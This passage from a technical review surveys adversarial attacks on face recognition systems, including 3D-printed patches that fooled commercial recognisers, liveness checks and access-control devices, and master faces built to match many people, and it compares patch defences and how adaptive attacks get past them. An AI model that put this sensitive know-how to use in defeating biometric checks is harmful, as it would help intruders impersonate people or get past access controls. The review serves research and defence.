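Yang and colleagues say that searching mesh points overfits the surrogate. The results around the eyes don't fit that explanation well, because an overfitted attack should at least fool the surrogate, ArcFace, and this one failed to in more than a third of cases. It seems more likely that the search got stuck. With the larger region, the mesh search rarely failed on ArcFace and transferred to CosFace slightly better than the search over model weights.

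AT3D's advantage over pixel-space patches also depends on the target. Across nine combinations of three surrogates and three patch shapes, AT3D beat EOT on the commercial service every time, usually by 40 points or more. On CosFace, EOT did better in five of the nine, including all three with a respirator-shaped patch.

The starting point of the search mattered more than most of these choices. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, starting from the attacker's shape and texture fooled CosFace in 29.75% of cases and a commercial service in 41.50%. Starting from the target's shape and texture, but keeping the attacker's pose, raised these rates to 61.25% and 84.75%. Xiao and colleagues found that the starting point also affects searches in pixel space. So a search over only 224 numbers can still get stuck at a poor solution, and some of AT3D's success must come from copying the target's face.

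AT3D can change shape and colour separately, so their effects can be compared, which would be difficult in EG3D. In attacks on the eye region with ArcFace as the surrogate, changing only shape and expression fooled CosFace in 53.00% of cases, changing only texture in 53.25%, and changing both in 59.00%. However, AT3D copies all the target's weights at the start, so the version that adjusted only shape and expression presumably kept the target's skin colours. The result therefore does not show that relief alone is as effective as colour alone.

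The physical tests were much larger than those of Face3DAdv. Yang and colleagues printed pieces for 50 attacker-target pairs. On three commercial recognition services, the average similarity score rose from between 8 and 24 to between 75 and 84. Each of four commercial liveness checks passed 41 to 48 of the 50 attackers. The team also tested two phones and two access-control systems, which combine recognition with liveness checks. One of these devices accepted 23 of 50 attackers, and the others accepted 6, 7 and 3 of 10. The device results are the most informative, because an average similarity score doesn't show how many attackers would have passed and a liveness check alone doesn't test identity.

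### One face that matches many people

AT3D needs a photograph of its target, but a master face is meant to match many enrolled people without any information about them. It exploits the uneven spread of feature vectors. Where many people's vectors lie close together, the vector of one well-placed face can fall within the matching threshold of several of them.

Liang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *3D Morphable Master Face*, used a morphable model to search for master faces. They targeted two face recognisers, one that uses ordinary pictures and one that compares depth maps, and counted a match only if both identified the face as the same person. A count of matches has no useful gradient, so they used an evolution strategy, as Lapid and colleagues did for detectors. They tried 22 combinations of shape and skin colour in each of 1,000 rounds, and penalised extreme shape values to keep the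 head anatomically plausible.

They compared this with a search in StyleGAN2's latent space that reconstructs a 3D shape from each generated picture. The morphable model's best face matched 6.60% of the 1,500 scans used in the search, and StyleGAN2's matched 2.87%. Each of 60 people contributed 25 scans, so 6.60% is 99 scans, about the number contributed by four people.

Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to entanglement. A step in StyleGAN2's latent space can change pose, expression, shape and colour together, while the morphable model has a separate code for each, and they kept pose and expression fixed. A 3D shape estimated from one picture is also unreliable, which puts the StyleGAN2 search at a disadvantage against the depth recogniser. EG3D, which they did not test, avoids that estimate by generating the shape directly, but it still links shape and colour.

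To cover more people, Liang and colleagues generated several master faces and blended them into new ones, but the faces barely transferred. On a different collection of people and with two different recognisers, the whole set matched 0.40% of one test group and 0.20% of another, or one or two people in each. A single real face matched 0.25% and 0.18% on average. On another collection, the set matched nobody.

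### Radiance fields and Gaussian splats

A radiance field represents a scene as densities and colours, as EG3D does. Researchers have also attacked other systems using radiance fields built from pictures of particular people or places. *UV-Attack* (2025) uses one that can represent a moving body. Its search edits a UV map of the person's surface directly, without passing gradients through the radiance field, and averages the loss over many body poses. EG3D has a similar role in NeRFTAP, where it supplies views and a texture map holds the pattern. Because a body bends, however, a change of pose in *UV-Attack* involves more than a new camera angle. *UV-Attack* hides people from detectors and does not address face recognition.

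A newer representation, 3D Gaussian splatting, builds a scene from many soft, coloured blobs. According to *DefenseSplat* (2026), each blob has its own position, size, orientation and colour, and a computer can render the scene in real time. The rendering is differentiable, so an attacker can adjust the blobs by gradient steps. In June 2025, *3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities* counted only two earlier studies of attacks on such scenes, and in 2026 *DefenseSplat* still called the subject largely underexplored.

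*3D FaceShell* (Bondurant, Das and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to face patches. Its method is meant to protect people who share a 3D avatar of themselves from vision-language models, which can answer questions about a picture and guess a person's age or ethnicity. The method places a shell of 50,000 extra blobs around a fixed avatar and adjusts only their colour and opacity. The search makes the rendered face resemble a generated picture of someone with different attributes, as measured by two image encoders, while keeping changes to the eyes, nose and lips small so that the person remains recognisable.

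Their test of view consistency is stricter than many in face recognition because it scores a view that the search never used. They optimised the shell on the front view and on views 15 degrees to the left, right, up and down, then tested it with the camera turned 15 degrees right and 15 degrees up at once. The figures are the share of answers that named the false attribute.

| Views in the search | View tested | VideoLLaMA3 | LLaVA-OV |
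|---|---|---|---|
| Five | Average of those five | 46.8% | 56.0% |
| Five | New view | 36.4% | 41.1% |
| Front only | New view | 23.4% | 26.6% |

Using five views in the search helped a good deal on the new view, but some of the effect was still specific to the angles searched, even though the new view is only slightly beyond them.

Bondurant and colleagues describe the language models as black boxes, but the four main ones use visual encoders from the same two families as the surrogates. The result for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model, is better evidence of transfer. Gemini named the false attribute in 31.1% of answers when the shell was seen from the front, compared with 2.9% without a shell. The strongest 2D attack reached 43.4% but changed the face much more, with an average ArcFace similarity to the original of 0.49, compared with 0.76 for the shell.

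FaceShell works in 3D, but it is more like pixel-space optimisation than a search in EG3D. If each blob has one colour, the search adjusts 200,000 separate numbers. Nothing learned from other faces restricts how these numbers combine, so the penalties have to keep the result inconspicuous. Removing the penalty on brightness changes raised the success rate on VideoLLaMA3 from 45.0% to 53.4% but lowered the similarity to the original face from 0.75 to 0.57.

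In other studies, the 3D model is the target. In *AdvSplat*, Qiao, Lu and colleagues (2026) altered the photographs that a network uses to build a splat scene. The changes were too faint to see, but they severely degraded the new views that the network rendered. In *Advancing Adversarial Robustness in GNeRFs*, Meng, Manicke and colleagues (2025) attacked similar networks that build radiance fields. Such an attack could matter to a recogniser that relies on a reconstructed head, but neither study is about face recognition.

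### From a search result to an object

These methods differ in how easily someone could make what they find.

| Method | What the search adjusts | Can the face's shape change? | Physical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat patch from EG3D | Latent code | No | None |
| NeRFTAP | Weights of a network that draws a texture | No | None |
| GaFaR | Weights of a mapping network, then the camera angle | Yes | Tablet and paper |
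| AT3D | 224 weights of a morphable model | Yes | 3D-printed, 50 pairs |
| Master faces | Shape and skin-colour codes | Yes | None |
| 3D FaceShell | Colour and opacity of 50,000 blobs | No | None |

EG3D has the widest range of appearances, including hair, beards and glasses. A morphable model can only blend the variations in its tables, which usually leave out hair. But an EG3D head is a field of densities without a definite surface. Or-El, Luo and colleagues (2022) argue in *StyleSDF* that this feature of 3D-aware GANs leads to poor depth maps that disagree between views. Anyone printing such a head would have to choose the density at which the skin begins, and the printed face could then differ from the one the recogniser was given during the search.

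A morphable model avoids that step because its output is already a coloured mesh, which a 3D printer can use. The fit is still inexact, because the software estimates the shape of the wearer's head from one photograph. FaceShell's blobs are partly transparent and float close to the avatar's surface, so there is no obvious way to make them from a physical material. This matters little because the avatar FaceShell protects exists only on a computer.

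## Do defences that stop pixel-space patches also stop latent-space ones?

Some defences that stop pixel-space patches don't stop latent-space ones. In face recognition tests published in 2024 and 2025, three single-image defences cut the success rate of impersonation with pixel-space patches to below 10%, but 31% to 68% of latent-space attacks still succeeded. Much of this gap depends on which patches the developers used to train the defence. A system that moves its camera and combines several views resisted both kinds of patch far better, though the evidence comes from simulations run by some of the researchers who designed the attacks.

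### How the single-picture defences work

The simplest defence is JPEG compression, which discards some of a picture's finest detail. This can destroy a faint perturbation, but a patch is a strong, visible pattern, so most of it survives.

Local gradient smoothing, or LGS, comes from *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018). It assumes that a patch is concentrated noise, with sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. The "gradients" in the name are these differences, not the gradients an attacker follows. The program measures them across the picture, scales them to run from 0 to 1, and selects the blocks where they are largest. It then suppresses the pixels there:

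new value = old value × (1 − λg)

where g is the scaled difference at that pixel and λ sets the strength. Smooth areas hardly change. LGS is a fixed rule and needs no training.

*Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021) replaced the fixed rule with a trained network, the segmenter. The defence, SAC, was built for object detectors. The segmenter estimates the probability that each pixel belongs to a patch, and the pixels above 0.5 form a rough mask. It is trained first on pictures with adversarial patches in known places, then on patches optimised to evade it.

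Because the rough mask may miss part of the patch, SAC then completes the shape. It blacks out every s by s pixel square that differs from the rough mask in at most γs² pixels. If the rough mask is accurate to within γ, the true patch must be one of these squares, so SAC removes all of it.

This certainty means that SAC can also remove parts of the image outside the patch. Suppose the patch is 10 by 10 pixels, the segmenter finds only its first eight columns, and γ is 0.2. The true square differs from the rough mask in 20 pixels out of 100, which is just within the limit. The squares one and two columns to the left also differ by 20 pixels, so SAC removes all three. Together they span 12 columns, two of which lie outside the patch.

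*PatchZero* (Xu et al., 2022) trains a network to mark patch pixels, widens the resulting mask by a few pixels and fills it with the dataset's average colour. On ImageNet photographs, this raised a classifier's accuracy under one pixel-space attack from 14.35% to 75.60%, compared with 81.42% for a perfect mask. The method relies on patches being highly textured and unlike natural images, and *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still describes them this way. Patches from a generator trained on photographs tend to be smoother and more like natural images.

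Defence against occlusion attacks (DOA) is a form of adversarial training, so it changes the recogniser instead of the picture. A program optimises rectangular patches against the recogniser and pastes them onto the training photographs, and the recogniser learns to give the right answer despite them.

### The results on simulated faces

In *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, Yang and colleagues compared these defences on CelebA-3D faces, with ArcFace as the recogniser and patches covering 8% of the picture. The table gives white-box impersonation rates on 100 pairs of people, for attacks not tailored to the defence. The last two rows show the defences that move the camera.

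| Defence | Accuracy without a patch | MIM | EOT | GenAP | Face3DAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.86% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 99.00% | 89.00% |
| JPEG | 89.98% | 99.00% | 100.00% | 99.00% | 93.00% |
| LGS | 83.50% | 5.10% | 7.21% | 33.67% | 30.61% |
| SAC, trained on noise | 86.83% | 6.06% | 9.09% | 67.68% | 64.64% |
| PatchZero, trained on noise | 87.58% | 4.17% | 5.21% | 59.38% | 45.83% |
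| SAC, trained on EOT patches | 80.55% | 3.16% | 3.16% | 18.94% | 22.11% |
| PatchZero, trained on EOT patches | 85.85% | 3.13% | 3.16% | 19.14% | 27.34% |
| DOA | 79.55% | 95.50% | 89.89% | 96.63% | 89.89% |
| EAD | 90.45% | 4.12% | 3.09% | 5.15% | 7.21% |
| REIN-EAD | 89.03% | 2.10% | 1.06% | 3.15% | 7.37% |

The defences LGS, SAC and PatchZero all stopped the pixel-space patches, made with MIM and EOT, much more often than the latent-space patches, made with GenAP and Face3DAdv.

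The rates are reported with more precision than 100 pairs can support. Many of them fit totals of 94 to 99 pairs, perhaps because the team left out pairs that the defended system already got wrong. EAD's 7.21% and REIN-EAD's 7.37% would then both mean seven successful attacks. The papers' tables disagree on whether the undefended rate for Face3DAdv is 89% or 98%, but either is far above the 7% that remained with a moving camera.

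### How much of the gap comes from training

Yang and colleagues trained the basic versions of SAC and PatchZero on patches of random noise to keep real attacks out of the segmenter's training data. Such a segmenter finds pixel-space patches because they resemble noise, but it misses a generated eyebrow, which looks less like noise. The original developers trained both defences on adversarial patches, so the noise-trained versions are weaker than the published ones.

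Retraining the segmenter on EOT patches cut GenAP's success rate against SAC from 67.68% to 18.94%, and Face3DAdv's from 64.64% to 22.11%. The new training set contained no generator-made patches, so the segmenter must have learned something broader than the look of one attack. The improvement is unlikely to come mainly from the segmenter masking more of every picture. SAC's accuracy on unpatched faces did fall by six points, but PatchZero, which used the same segmenter, lost less than two points, while GenAP's success rate against it fell by 40 points.

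Training data can't explain the whole gap. After retraining, latent-space patches still succeeded in 19% to 27% of cases, compared with about 3% for pixel-space ones. LGS has no training data but shows a gap too, probably because it acts only on sharp differences between pixels, and generated patches have fewer of them. When the patches grew to 12% of the picture, GenAP's success rate against LGS rose to 61.85%, while MIM's reached 7.21%.

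Training a segmenter on EOT patches does not prepare it for every unfamiliar pattern. Yang and colleagues also tested patches that hide generated cars from a detector. The retrained PatchZero restored average precision to 85.31% against EOT patches, close to the 88.55% for unpatched cars. Average precision was only 43.36% against a camouflage of coloured polygons that matched the surroundings.

DOA's poor result may have more to do with its settings than with adversarial training in general. Its training patches for faces were optimised in ten steps of two colour levels, so no colour value could change by more than 20 levels. Colour values in the pixel-space patches used in the test could change by up to 225. In a separate experiment on classifying objects, the team used 30 steps of eight levels for DOA's training patches, and white-box attacks then succeeded in less than 8% of cases. The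 task was different, but the comparison suggests the patches used to train the face recogniser were too weak.

### A benchmark on pedestrians

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), who had no part in designing GenAP, Face3DAdv or the camera-moving defences, tested 11 defences on person detectors in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. The patches they used included the BigGAN patches of Hu and colleagues and the diffusion patches of Lin and colleagues. The table gives average precision for people, averaged over detectors, so higher numbers mean a better defence. The pixel-space column is for the method of Thys and colleagues.

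| Defence | Pixel-space patch | BigGAN patch | Diffusion patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.89% | 73.48% | 71.23% |
| SAC | 52.37% | 73.47% | 71.42% |
| NAPGuard | 74.36% | 81.26% | 74.01% |
| PAD | 68.36% | 83.15% | 84.59% |
| NutNet | 72.32% | 80.50% | 81.32% |

SAC raised precision by 18 points against the pixel-space patch and by almost nothing against the generated ones. The generated patches did less damage to begin with, so any defence had less to recover. But SAC also hardly detected the generated patches. The overlap between its mask and the patch was 20.92% for the pixel-space patch, 0.07% for BigGAN and 1.32% for diffusion.

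The generated patches escaped the defence but were still weaker attacks on person detectors than the pixel-space patches. With SAC in place, the detectors' precision in finding people was 52.37% against the pixel-space patch and 73.47% against the BigGAN one. The BigGAN patch was also weaker under the other three defences in the table. On faces, GenAP was about as strong as the pixel-space methods before any defence was added, so getting past the defence gives it an advantage.

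Zheng and colleagues concluded that these defences failed because they had been trained on too narrow a range of patches. They found that pixel-space patches are statistically similar to one another, while generated patches are less similar to them. Earlier researchers had blamed the failures on natural-looking patches having less high-frequency detail, but Zheng and colleagues measured the frequencies and found little difference.

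Retraining on a large and varied set of patches raised the score of NAPGuard, a trained patch detector, from 71.37% to 85.71% against diffusion patches. However, the new training set included patches from both generators, and the two kinds of patch that Zheng and colleagues left out of it were pixel-space designs. The experiment therefore doesn't show how a retrained defence would cope with an unfamiliar generator. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) also names patches from outside the training data as a continuing weakness of current defences.

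The finding about frequencies may not apply to the LGS results on faces. Attacks on detectors usually penalise abrupt colour changes, so even their pixel-space patches are fairly smooth. The basic forms of MIM and EOT have no such penalty, so their patches contain more sharp noise for LGS to find.

Certified defences come with a proof that covers any pattern up to a stated size, whether or not a generator produced it, so the patch's appearance does not matter. However, they perform less well and rely on strict assumptions about the number and size of patches. Against one pixel-space patch on YOLOv3, the two certified defences in the benchmark reached 68.50% and 69.16%, compared with 87.42% for NutNet, which has no such proof. Zheng and colleagues did not report how the certified defences performed against generated patches.

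### Why dodging is different

Removing the patch is enough to stop impersonation, because without it the wearer no longer resembles the target. In dodging, the attacker also succeeds if the defence hides so much of the face that the recogniser can't match it. These are the white-box dodging rates from the same tests on simulated faces:

| Defence | MIM | EOT | GenAP | Face3DAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
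| LGS | 49.47% | 52.63% | 74.00% | 77.89% |
| SAC, trained on noise | 73.46% | 73.20% | 92.85% | 78.57% |
| SAC, trained on EOT patches | 78.78% | 78.57% | 79.59% | 85.85% |
| PatchZero, trained on noise | 6.89% | 8.04% | 58.44% | 57.14% |
| PatchZero, trained on EOT patches | 6.12% | 6.25% | 14.29% | 20.41% |
| EAD | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2.10% | 13.68% |
| REIN-EAD | 1.04% | 2.04% | 5.15% | 13.54% |

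SAC failed even against pixel-space patches, which its segmenter finds easily. PatchZero used the same segmenter and stopped more than 90% of them, so the difference must come from what each defence does with the mask. SAC expands the mask into squares and blacks them out, while PatchZero keeps roughly the original outline and fills it with an average colour. *Embodied Active Defense* shows an example where SAC's completed mask covers the eyes and nose, and notes that a better segmenter makes this more likely.

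Many of SAC's failures probably occur because part of the face is missing, with little contribution from the adversarial pattern. Testing a harmless patch of the same size would have shown how many, but neither paper reports that test. PatchZero allows a fairer comparison of the two search spaces, and latent-space patches remained clearly more effective than pixel-space ones against it.

### Combining views from a moving camera

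Active defence lets the recognition system choose what it sees next. The 2024 version, EAD, has a perception model and a movement policy. At step t, the perception model f takes the new view oₜ and its summary of earlier views, bₜ₋₁, and returns a face vector yₜ and an updated summary. The policy π then chooses the next camera rotation, aₜ:

(yₜ, bₜ) = f(oₜ, bₜ₋₁)

aₜ = π(bₜ)

EAD uses a fixed ArcFace network to turn each view into 512 numbers. A transformer, a type of network that processes sequences, combines the numbers from all the views so far. It was trained on faces of 2,500 people, with patches added to 40% of the training data. These patches were random noise, like those used to train the basic SAC and PatchZero. EAD therefore stopped latent-space patches without training on any adversarial patch, though it had up to four views of each face while the other defences had one.

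Random views alone had stopped most GenAP patches but few Face3DAdv ones. *Embodied Active Defense* added the learned parts one at a time:

| System | GenAP | Face3DAdv |
|---|---|---|
| Random views, no learned combination | 8.33% | 76.77% |
| Random views, learned combination | 22.19% | 30.77% |
| Learned movement as well | 7.23% | 11.34% |
| Noise patches in training as well | 5.15% | 7.21% |

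Most of the improvement against Face3DAdv came from learning how to combine the views, before the system learned where to move. Unlike a simple average, a trained model can give less weight to features that don't fit the rest of the sequence, although the papers don't examine whether this explains the improvement. Against GenAP, the learned combination did worse than the simple average until the system also learned where to move.

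The policy helps by choosing informative views. In the published examples, it moves the camera to angles from which the patch has little effect. The camera's rotation was limited so that it couldn't turn far enough to put the patch out of sight.

EAD's policy is greedy, meaning that each move aims for the largest immediate reduction in uncertainty about the person's identity. This can send the camera back and forth between views it has already seen. REIN-EAD, the 2025 version, plans over up to 16 steps and learns by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error with a reward. If Lₜ is the prediction error after step t, the reward for that step is

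rₜ = Lₜ₋₁ − γLₜ

where γ, set at 0.95, makes later rewards count for less. When the discounted rewards for H steps are added up, the intermediate errors cancel and leave L₀ − γᴴLᴴ. A move that makes the prediction worse for a moment therefore costs nothing overall if it leads to a better final answer. Trial and error also removes the need to pass gradients through the renderer, which EAD required.

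REIN-EAD was trained on patches optimised in advance against its own visual network, so the retrained SAC and PatchZero are the closest comparisons. Against Face3DAdv, it performed only negligibly better than EAD on both impersonation and dodging attacks, despite its longer sequence.

EAD and REIN-EAD were less effective against larger patches. When patches covered 12% of the picture, Face3DAdv dodged EAD in 34.84% of cases and REIN-EAD in 34.02%, about the same as the retrained PatchZero at 30.61%. More views can't recover features that the patch covers from every permitted angle. In the object classification experiment, REIN-EAD persistently labelled a green doll as broccoli when a patch covered the doll's face. A real system would also need a movable camera, several cameras or a cooperative person. The reported processing time of 11.5 milliseconds per picture covers only the computation.

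### When the attacker knows the defence

An adaptive attack takes the defence into account while optimising the patch. For JPEG and LGS, Yang and colleagues computed gradients as if the defence returned the picture unchanged. For SAC and PatchZero, they replaced the yes-or-no decision about each pixel with a differentiable approximation. Under these attacks, the PatchZero trained on EOT patches, which had limited MIM to about 3%, let through 98.99% of impersonations in the worst case, and the retrained SAC let through 51.73%.

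The active defences are harder to attack because each view depends on the previous camera movement. They were tested against patches optimised over random camera movements, patches meant to disrupt the perception model's summary, and patches meant to make the policy keep the camera still. EAD was also tested against an attack that passed gradients through the whole four-step sequence.

| Adaptive attack | EAD, impersonation | EAD, dodging | REIN-EAD, impersonation | REIN-EAD, dodging |
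|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random camera movements | 8.33% | 22.11% | 4.21% | 8.16% |
| Perception model alone | 1.04% | 10.11% | 2.11% | 3.06% |
| Movement policy alone | 9.38% | 16.84% | 2.17% | 2.06% |
| Whole sequence | 7.29% | 15.79% | not tested | not tested |

In the main results, REIN-EAD's worst case is 7.37% for impersonation and 14.43% for dodging, but its highest rates in this table are 4.21% and 8.16%. The 7.37% matches the rate for ordinary Face3DAdv patches, and the source of the 14.43% is unclear. If ordinary patches were the strongest attack, the adaptive attacks on REIN-EAD were poorly optimised, because an attacker who knows more should do at least as well. In that case, the low rates reflect the difficulty of optimising the attacks, and a better attack might succeed more often.

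Attacking EAD by following the true gradients through its whole sequence worked less well than averaging over random movements. The team attributes this to vanishing or exploding gradients. Without a memory-saving technique, four steps needed nearly 90 gigabytes of graphics memory, and even with it the team could not attack REIN-EAD's 16 steps from end to end. In the object classification test, an adaptive attack raised the success rate against REIN-EAD from about 4% to 28.96%, so the defence is not equally resistant in every task.

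Zheng and colleagues also found that adaptive attacks got past many of the single-picture defences on pedestrians. Adding a smoothness term to the attacker's objective easily defeated LGS. The term gives a pixel-space patch the smoothness that a generator provides automatically. PAD was harder to defeat, probably because it relies on a large segmentation model whose gradients are difficult to use. Their benchmark did not include active defence.

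Xiao Yang, Hang Su and Jun Zhu co-wrote the Face3DAdv attack and the EAD and REIN-EAD defences. They are well placed to run Face3DAdv correctly, but an independent team would have more reason to keep searching for a patch that defeats the defences.
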